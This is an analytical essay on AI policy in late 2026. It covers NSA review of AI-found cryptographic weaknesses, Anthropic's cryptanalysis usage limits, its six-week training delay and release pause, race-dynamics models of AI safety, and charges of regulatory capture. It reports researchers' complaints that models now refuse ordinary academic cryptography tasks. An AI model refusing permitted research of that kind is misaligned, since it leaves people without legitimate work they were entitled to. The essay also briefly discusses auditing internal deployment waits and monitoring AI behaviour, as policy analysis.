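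The NSA is an awkward choice for this role because it both protects American communications and breaks into other people's. A first look at every new weakness would help it warn defenders, but would also give its code-breakers time to use the weakness before anyone fixed it. The government's process for deciding which software flaws to keep secret has the same conflict. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew about the December weaknesses. Whitehouse called the discovery new, but an agency that had found it earlier would have had good reason to keep it secret, so outsiders cannot tell.

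People have some historical reason for suspicion. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026), published on December 7 by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, describes two cases. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, an encryption device whose keys the government would hold so that it could read messages when authorised. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it, and the government eventually abandoned the plan. In 2013 documents leaked by Edward Snowden revealed that the NSA had secretly influenced a NIST standard for generating keys, and NIST later withdrew the algorithm.

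The Clipper case supports Castro's argument particularly well, because Blaze, an outsider, found a flaw that the government's own experts had missed or accepted. Under the proposed rules, a researcher in Blaze's position who wanted to use an advanced AI model might need permission from the agency whose work he was criticising.

On December 8 the NSA replied that it was working with AI companies to protect their research and staff from foreign spies, and denied that it wanted to slow technological progress. The University of Michigan cryptographer Paul Grubbs relays this reply with open disbelief in *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (2026). Protection from spies would explain guarding the companies' results closely, and even a pause, since spies cannot steal discoveries that have not been made. It does not explain why the NSA should be the first to see discoveries by people who never asked for its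 protection.

VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. This secret is harder to defend. Public rules can justify secret details, as Thompson argued, but here even the system's existence was secret. The NSA's decisions may all have been sensible, but customers, rival developers and Congress cannot tell without published rules.

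### Anthropic's new limits on cryptography

On December 8 Anthropic banned customers from using Claude to develop new or better ways of breaking widely used cryptography, or to solve the mathematical problems that its security depends on. Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* says that new safeguards enforce the rule on Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The safeguards apply even to customers Anthropic has vetted for security work. Co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that AI was improving quickly at mathematics and "our safeguards need to keep pace", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic bans Claude from developing new ways to crack encryption*.

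Anthropic had learned from the dispute over Fable's hidden limit in June, and it announced this limit. It said it would soon label affected requests "cryptanalysis", the study of how to break codes. Customers can still add encryption to an app or fix bugs in cryptographic software. But Anthropic admits that the safeguards may block some legitimate work, including the design of new cryptography and research in related areas such as number theory.

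The company expects the change to affect fewer than 0.006% of Opus sessions, or 60 in a million. That share is small, but the affected sessions will not be spread evenly among users. Suppose that 500 of every million sessions involve research on cryptography. If all 60 affected sessions were among them, the safeguards would interrupt 12% of cryptography research sessions.

The limit also covers attacks on the post-quantum standards. Governments and companies are telling everyone to move to these algorithms quickly, and confidence in them depends on many people having tried to break them. In July Anthropic helped academics create CryptanalysisBench, a set of tests that others could use to measure how well AI models attack ciphers. But Claude may now refuse an academic's request to attack a standard cipher. Anthropic's own researchers can presumably still use the models without these safeguards,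 so the ability to test the new standards with the best tools will be concentrated in a few companies.

Grubbs was writing about restrictions of this kind when Anthropic announced its own. He accepts the safety concerns are legitimate but fears broad limits would be a catastrophe for public research. Colleagues had told him that models were refusing ordinary academic tasks they would have done a few weeks earlier. He expects large companies to negotiate exceptions that start-ups and independent researchers cannot. The engineers who have to replace the weak algorithms would also lose help identifying vulnerable systems and designing secure replacements.

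His prediction that American cryptographers will leave for Europe is more speculative, and it depends on European researchers having access to models without similar limits. He admits that the restrictions would hurt his own work. But his point about defenders is hard to dismiss, because Anthropic made no exception for vetted security teams. Tiered access could let such teams, and academics with a record in the field, test standard algorithms if they agree to report serious findings before publishing them. Anthropic would have to vet these people and would sometimes make mistakes, but it already vets users for other kinds of hacking.

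On the same day, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, went further, suggesting that some dangerous abilities, including breaking encryption, might be reserved for government institutions and national laboratories. That would protect people only if governments were more careful with such abilities than companies are, and the theft of EternalBlue from the NSA is a reason to doubt that they are.

### What the companies and the government could have said

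Naming the affected family of algorithms would have helped organisations decide what to replace first, but it would also have helped rivals decide where to look. If attacking each algorithm cost as much as the July attacks did, a rival with ten candidates would spend about $1 million trying them all, and knowing the right one would save $900,000. That is a small sum for a government but might matter to a criminal group. Refusing to name the family probably protected very little from December 7, when the New York Times identified elliptic curves as an area of concern.

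The companies could not have denied the false rumours without confirming the true one. If people suspect three algorithms and a company rules out two, it has named the third. A developer that wants to keep the name secret has to refuse to comment on any of them, so the false rumours continue along with the true one. It is better to decide before the first announcement whether the name can stay secret for long, and to include it if it cannot.

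Explaining the severity more clearly would have been safer than naming the algorithm, and almost as useful. The government could have said whether a state with the largest existing computers could carry out an attack now, and whether the attack would threaten stored messages, signatures or both. "No immediate threat to the public" may be true for someone paying a gas bill but misleading for a journalist whose sources must stay secret for ten years. Vague reassurance can also reduce trust, as it did in Petersen's vaccine experiments. An exact figure for the cost of an attack could encourage rivals to attempt one, but a broad range would add little to what they had already learned from the word "weakness".

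The companies also gave no date for publishing the details. People can measure when migration is complete, whereas nobody could say when society would be ready for GPT-2 after OpenAI withheld it. Publishing the full method on a fixed day would still be risky, because some hospitals will migrate late, as some did with the Windows patch before WannaCry. Stored messages will also remain readable. A better promise would be to review on a named date, such as July 1, 2027, whether to keep the details secret, and then either publish them or explain the delay to an outside body. This would press slow organisations to act and prevent the details from staying secret indefinitely by default.

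All organisations can prepare to switch algorithms quickly. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes this ability as the real measure of readiness. An organisation that can switch quickly doesn't need to know which algorithm is weak today, and will cope better when someone finds a weakness in the replacement.

Briefing independent experts would probably have done the most good. CIRG already existed, and its assessment of the lattice papers had calmed people within days. Its members could have read the secret findings and published a judgement on how serious they were and how quickly to migrate, without describing the method. Soghoian wants cryptographers to be briefed and free to talk, and wants NIST rather than the NSA to speak for the government. Whitehouse's confirmation helped, but he works for a government security agency and the NSA briefed him.

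Telling a handful of academic cryptographers would have made a leak only slightly more likely, because staff at two AI companies, officials in two countries and at least one internet company already knew. Unlike the NSA, academic cryptographers do not intercept anyone's messages. Some, such as Goldwasser, have companies of their own and would need to declare that interest.

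## Anthropic's release pause of November 2026 and competition between developers

On November 30, 2026, the day Anthropic published its lattice papers, its chief executive also announced that the company was slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law to govern how fast companies develop the most capable AI, and described the voluntary steps Anthropic was already taking. It had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous collection of text.) It had also paused the general release of new frontier models, the most capable ones, until its filters against misuse improved. After training each such model, it would wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable.

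Anthropic delayed the training because it wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, which is how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. Amodei said that no security incident, or credible suspicion of one, had prompted the delay. The company would extend it if it was not satisfied by January.

### Who goes without what

| Measure | Who goes without | What Anthropic can still do |
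|---|---|---|
| Training delay of at least six weeks | Everyone, including Anthropic | Continue its other research |
| Pause in general releases | Customers and the public | Use the finished models itself |
| 14-day wait | Anthropic's capabilities researchers | Use the new model for other work, and older models for any work |

The training delay resembles the pause that flu scientists announced in 2012, because it postpones the creation of something dangerous. The release pause is ordinary withholding. If Anthropic kept a model off the market for 60 days, its researchers could use it to improve the next model during the last 46 of those days.

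Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. But in his sentence about the release pause, Amodei names neither the models nor the standard the filters had failed to meet. OpenAI had published the share of attempted jailbreaks that Astra refused. A similar figure from Anthropic would have let outsiders judge how far short the filters fell and when the pause should end.

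### Six weeks' delay for two or three days' effect

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, tried to estimate how much time these measures would gain. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect.

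The figure is so low because Anthropic's research continues. While researchers wait to start a large training run, they can improve their methods and test them on smaller models, so a run that starts in January should produce a better model than one started in November. Lifland estimates that the company recovers about 39 or 40 of the 42 lost days.

The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept to it, because it would apply to every new model. Lifland estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by 37 days. During each wait, researchers would keep using the best existing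 model, which would be only slightly worse. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's plans to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he revised the 50 to 85.

These estimates all depend on one model of a process that nobody has observed, and Lifland stresses how uncertain they are. They also leave out the main purpose of the training delay, which is to give engineers more time to make the weights harder to steal. The engineers get six extra weeks even if the researchers lose only three days of progress.

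Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. He and Lifland can both be right, since Anthropic may lose six weeks of sales from its next model while its technical position hardly changes. The commercial loss could also be smaller than it looks. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and was about to use its computing power for their later stages of training anyway, and outsiders had no way to tell.

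### What rivals did that autumn

Anthropic's six-week delay was three-quarters as long as the gap between two models from its main rival, OpenAI, which had released GPT-6 Astra eight weeks after putting GPT-5.6 Sol on general sale. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, the month Anthropic had planned to start training. Progress was also speeding up, so six weeks represented more progress than it would have in 2025. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had just released a graph that shows remarkable acceleration in pretraining over about a year, according to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026).

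But OpenAI also held back. In September it promised to slow down and paused the training of its most capable models, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). By early December, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were all asking for strict limits, and VandeHei and Allen (2026) concluded in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that the companies did not trust themselves to control what they were making.

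Pachocki suggested that all developers agree not to train models below a certain perplexity, a measure of a model's uncertainty about the next word, until people could monitor AI behaviour better. No company would fall behind by obeying, because all of them would stop at the same point. Larsen and colleagues support the idea but warn that developers could cheat. For example, a model that never used the letter Z would predict ordinary text badly and so have a higher perplexity, but it could still be extremely capable.

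### Bostrom on openness and races

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom explains why a developer with close rivals would find it hard to pause. He also argues that publishing code and research spreads current techniques faster, and that the short-term effects are mostly good because more people can use the techniques at little extra cost.

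He is concerned with the final stages of a race to build extremely advanced AI. If all developers have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them will be close to the lead. Suppose that making a system safe takes six months of extra work, which can start only when the rest of the system is finished. A developer that is a year ahead can do the work and still be first, but one that is only three months ahead may be overtaken, if it does the work, by someone who skips it. The same applies to a safety measure that makes a system slower. As the number of capable developers grows, one of them is more likely to go ahead without adequate safeguards, and it is harder for all of them to agree to wait.

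Companies that give away model weights to attract customers or weaken a competitor contribute to this crowding, and so do companies that publish their methods to recruit researchers. Bostrom notes that ambitious young scientists prefer employers who let them publish.

Bostrom thinks openness about safety methods and an organisation's goals is probably beneficial, but openness about code, scientific ideas and possibly capabilities could intensify a race. This complicates the distinction between risk information and dangerous knowledge. When a system card reports how well a model hacks, customers can use it to judge how dangerous the model is, and competitors can use it to see how far behind they are.

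### A race between two developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had already examined that effect in a mathematical model of several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum called μ (mu), and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow the team down, and the team with the highest score wins.

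The winner's safety level is also its chance of success, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 builds a successful AI 70% of the time and causes a disaster the other 30%. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the team's enmity (*e*). A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, skill mostly decides the race, and when it is low, teams can gain a lot by reducing safety.

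Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team chooses the safety level that serves it best given what the others choose, a situation economists call a Nash equilibrium. They work out the result when teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, when each knows only its own, and when all know everyone's.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2. Team A happens to have a capability of 1.5, and team B has 1.2.

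If neither team knows any of this, both choose full safety. If A cut its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning would rise from 50% to about 55%. But only 90% of those wins would avoid disaster, so its chance of winning safely would fall to about 49%. A therefore keeps its precautions and wins with no risk of disaster.

If each team knows its own capability, its best choice is a safety level of half that capability. A chooses 0.75 and B chooses 0.6. A still wins, by 0.75 to 0.6, but now with a 25% risk of disaster.

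If both capabilities are public, both developers know that A leads by 0.3. If A chose a safety level of 0.5, B could choose slightly less than 0.2 and win the race with nearly a 20% chance of avoiding disaster. A can prevent this only by lowering its own safety level to 0.3, because B then could not overtake it even by taking no precautions. A then wins the race with a 70% risk of disaster.

| What the teams know | Winner's safety level (never more than 1) | Team A's level in the example |
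|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | μ ÷ (enmity × number of teams) | 1 |
| Only their own | Winner's capability ÷ (enmity × number of rivals + 1) | 0.75 |
| Everyone's | Winner's lead ÷ enmity | 0.3 |

The overall risk of disaster is the average risk over all the capabilities the teams might have. The table below shows the results of the paper's formulas for the example and three other races.

| Race | Nobody's capability known | Only their own | Everyone's |
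|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, μ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Teams that dislike each other less take fewer risks, and in these examples five teams are more dangerous than two. Ignorance is always safest, but private knowledge is not always safer than public knowledge. In the bottom row, where cutting corners matters most, a team can be somewhat cautious if it can see that it has a clear lead, but not if it knows only that its own capability is low.

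### Which assumptions drive the result

Armstrong and colleagues assume that making AI safer slows its development. In a LessWrong discussion of their paper, one reader objected that developers might have to make AI safe, at least in some respects, for it to work well in the real world. Amodei's strategy for Anthropic, which he calls a "Race to the Top", depends on a similar idea. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If caution attracts good researchers, it slows a developer less than Armstrong and colleagues assume and might even help the developer win.

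The model also has a single race with one winner, whereas real developers release model after model and overtake one another. The teams can't negotiate, and the paper does not consider what would happen if they could inspect each other's precautions. Its authors acknowledge that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach by interfering with trust. An outside evaluator's report that a rival is taking proper care could make it easier for a developer to do the same, and the model provides no reason to withhold such a report.

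Developers cannot return to complete ignorance, because anyone can test the models that competitors sell. They can hide only what their unreleased models can do. Their choice is therefore closest to the one between private and public knowledge. In the example, that difference is 33% against 42%, and it can disappear or reverse. This is some reason not to boast about an unreleased model, but a weak reason to keep dangerous test results from the people the model will affect.

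### What a leader gains by withholding

Bostrom also gives an argument against secrecy. If rivals are closely matched, no single developer is likely to become powerful enough to keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. He quotes Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, who wanted to give AI to as many people as possible so that no small group could have "AI superpower". In *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016), the AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna likewise wrote that many people were justifiably afraid of concentrating such power in a few hands.

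However, openness might not spread power as widely as Musk hoped. Bostrom points out that when everyone has the same algorithms, computing power matters more, which favours governments and rich companies. A small group could still win if the only thing missing were a clever idea that it could add to everyone else's published work.

The more immediate worry in 2026 was what developers did with models that nobody else could use. The partners in Project Glasswing had gained an advantage over excluded firms by finding flaws faster. A developer that uses an unreleased model to build its successor could gain a more lasting advantage, because each improvement helps it make the next. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, regards a November report by METR on the automation of AI research inside Anthropic as substantial evidence that superintelligence is less than two years away.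 That forecast is bold, but even much slower progress would matter to competitors who have only an older public model.

A pause in public releases does not prevent this. The 14-day wait addresses it directly, but Anthropic decides which models "advance the frontier" and when their training has ended. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests a way to check compliance with such a rule. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the model's exact weights, and could use that version only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed. The auditor would not need the weights themselves. Anthropic already has evaluators from METR and two other organisations working inside the company with access similar to an employee's, so it could ask them to monitor the wait and publish whether staff had complied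 with it.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets the government to regulate it in ways that serve the industry instead of the public. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) also suggested that the companies might want rules that would secure their position and keep new competitors out. In June, many of Verasight's respondents had thought the same about AI companies' proposals in general.

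Rules can have that effect even if nobody intends it. Amodei's proposed law would require risk assessments, outside testing and resident evaluators. If complying cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, but 40% for one with $50 million.

In October, Sacks criticised a bill written by Anthropic that would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations as a frontier model. He wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). His objection to a fixed threshold is a good one, because computing gets cheaper. If the price halved every two years, a start-up could reach the threshold in four years for a quarter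 of what it costs now. A threshold that rose with the abilities of the leading models would avoid this.

Amodei anticipated the charge in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), where he wrote that Anthropic had long argued for regulation even when people accused it of hype or regulatory capture. His November proposals include terms that a company seeking protection would normally avoid. In passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says federal law should be a minimum that states are mostly free to exceed, and that obeying it should not shield a company from lawsuits over harm it causes. He also wants the government to be able to block a frontier company's training runs and its internal use of a model, which would restrict Anthropic more than a start-up.

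These terms are good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, but they don't fully refute it. Large companies can afford lawyers in 50 states more easily than small ones. The waiting period is the part of the plan least likely to protect leaders, because it would mainly delay whichever company had the most capable new model and give the others time to catch up. The testing requirements are more likely to burden small firms, so a fair law would need to exempt those firms until their models became dangerous.

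Sacks had made a different argument in September, that the companies did not need the government's permission to slow down, as Bolt (2026) reports in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. That is plainly true, but 1,386 employees of AI companies had written in July, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), that each company was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Anthropic partly answered Sacks by pausing without waiting for a law. The length of the pause also supported the employees' point, because Anthropic waited only 14 days on its own but wanted all developers to wait at least 60.

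Others objected that the plan asked for too little. Lifland wants companies to stop AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international agreement. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reply that an American slowdown would also slow China, because its companies would have less capable American models to copy or steal. The House committees' evidence that Chinese developers had been copying American models makes this more plausible, but does not show how much China would slow.

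### Whether a pause is better evidence than a promise

A release pause, unlike OpenAI's silence about GPT-4, is good evidence of concern for safety if the company expects to lose more from the delay than it gains in reputation or influence. A company interested only in profit would avoid such a pause. Economists call this a costly signal.

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, after an offering that raised $81 billion, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The pause was the company's first major public decision about a model since then. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened. Parekh (2026), who writes an AI newsletter, relayed a Reuters report that they reached $98.85 in early trading, up about 8%, after falling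 below the $83 offer price the week before. At $98.85, the shares sold in the offering were worth about $7 billion more than at the previous close.

This makes the pause look profitable, though one morning's trading in a volatile new stock is poor evidence of its effects. Investors may have expected the delay to do little harm, as Lifland's estimate suggests for technical progress, or they may have thought that careful companies attract customers and avoid disasters. The signal also depends on what Anthropic expected when it decided to wait, and the company could not have been sure that investors would approve.

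The listing also affects how convincing the delay is. Anthropic announced it 11 days after its shares began trading, so the news could not lower the price it received for them. But it now has outside shareholders who may object to lost sales, and a pause would be more convincing if they opposed it than if they rewarded it. American law also penalises public companies that materially mislead their investors. This gives people somewhat more reason to believe that Anthropic has delayed the training, but no more reason to believe that safety was the motive.

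The company also had political reasons to look responsible. Johnson notes that Democrats had just won the House of Representatives in an election marked by a backlash against AI, and that their leader had promised to make regulating AI a priority. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the listing. A company that cared only about profit might have accepted a short delay to improve its standing with the Democrats or the protesters.

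Anthropic's less publicised decisions may be stronger evidence. Nolan reports that the company had indefinitely moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Skilled researchers are scarce, and moving them slows the work that continues during a training delay. Outsiders can't yet tell how long the reassigned staff will stay in their new roles.

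The pause also did not show whether slowing down increases public trust. Most of Just Capital's respondents had expected it to, but they did not have in mind a six-week delay at one company whose shares then rose. People who already doubted Anthropic could easily read the announcement as more advertising.

January will be a better test, because a second delay would be more expensive if OpenAI or Google had released a better model by then. If Anthropic published its criteria beforehand and let its resident evaluators report whether it had met them, people could judge its decision to resume training as well as its decision to stop.
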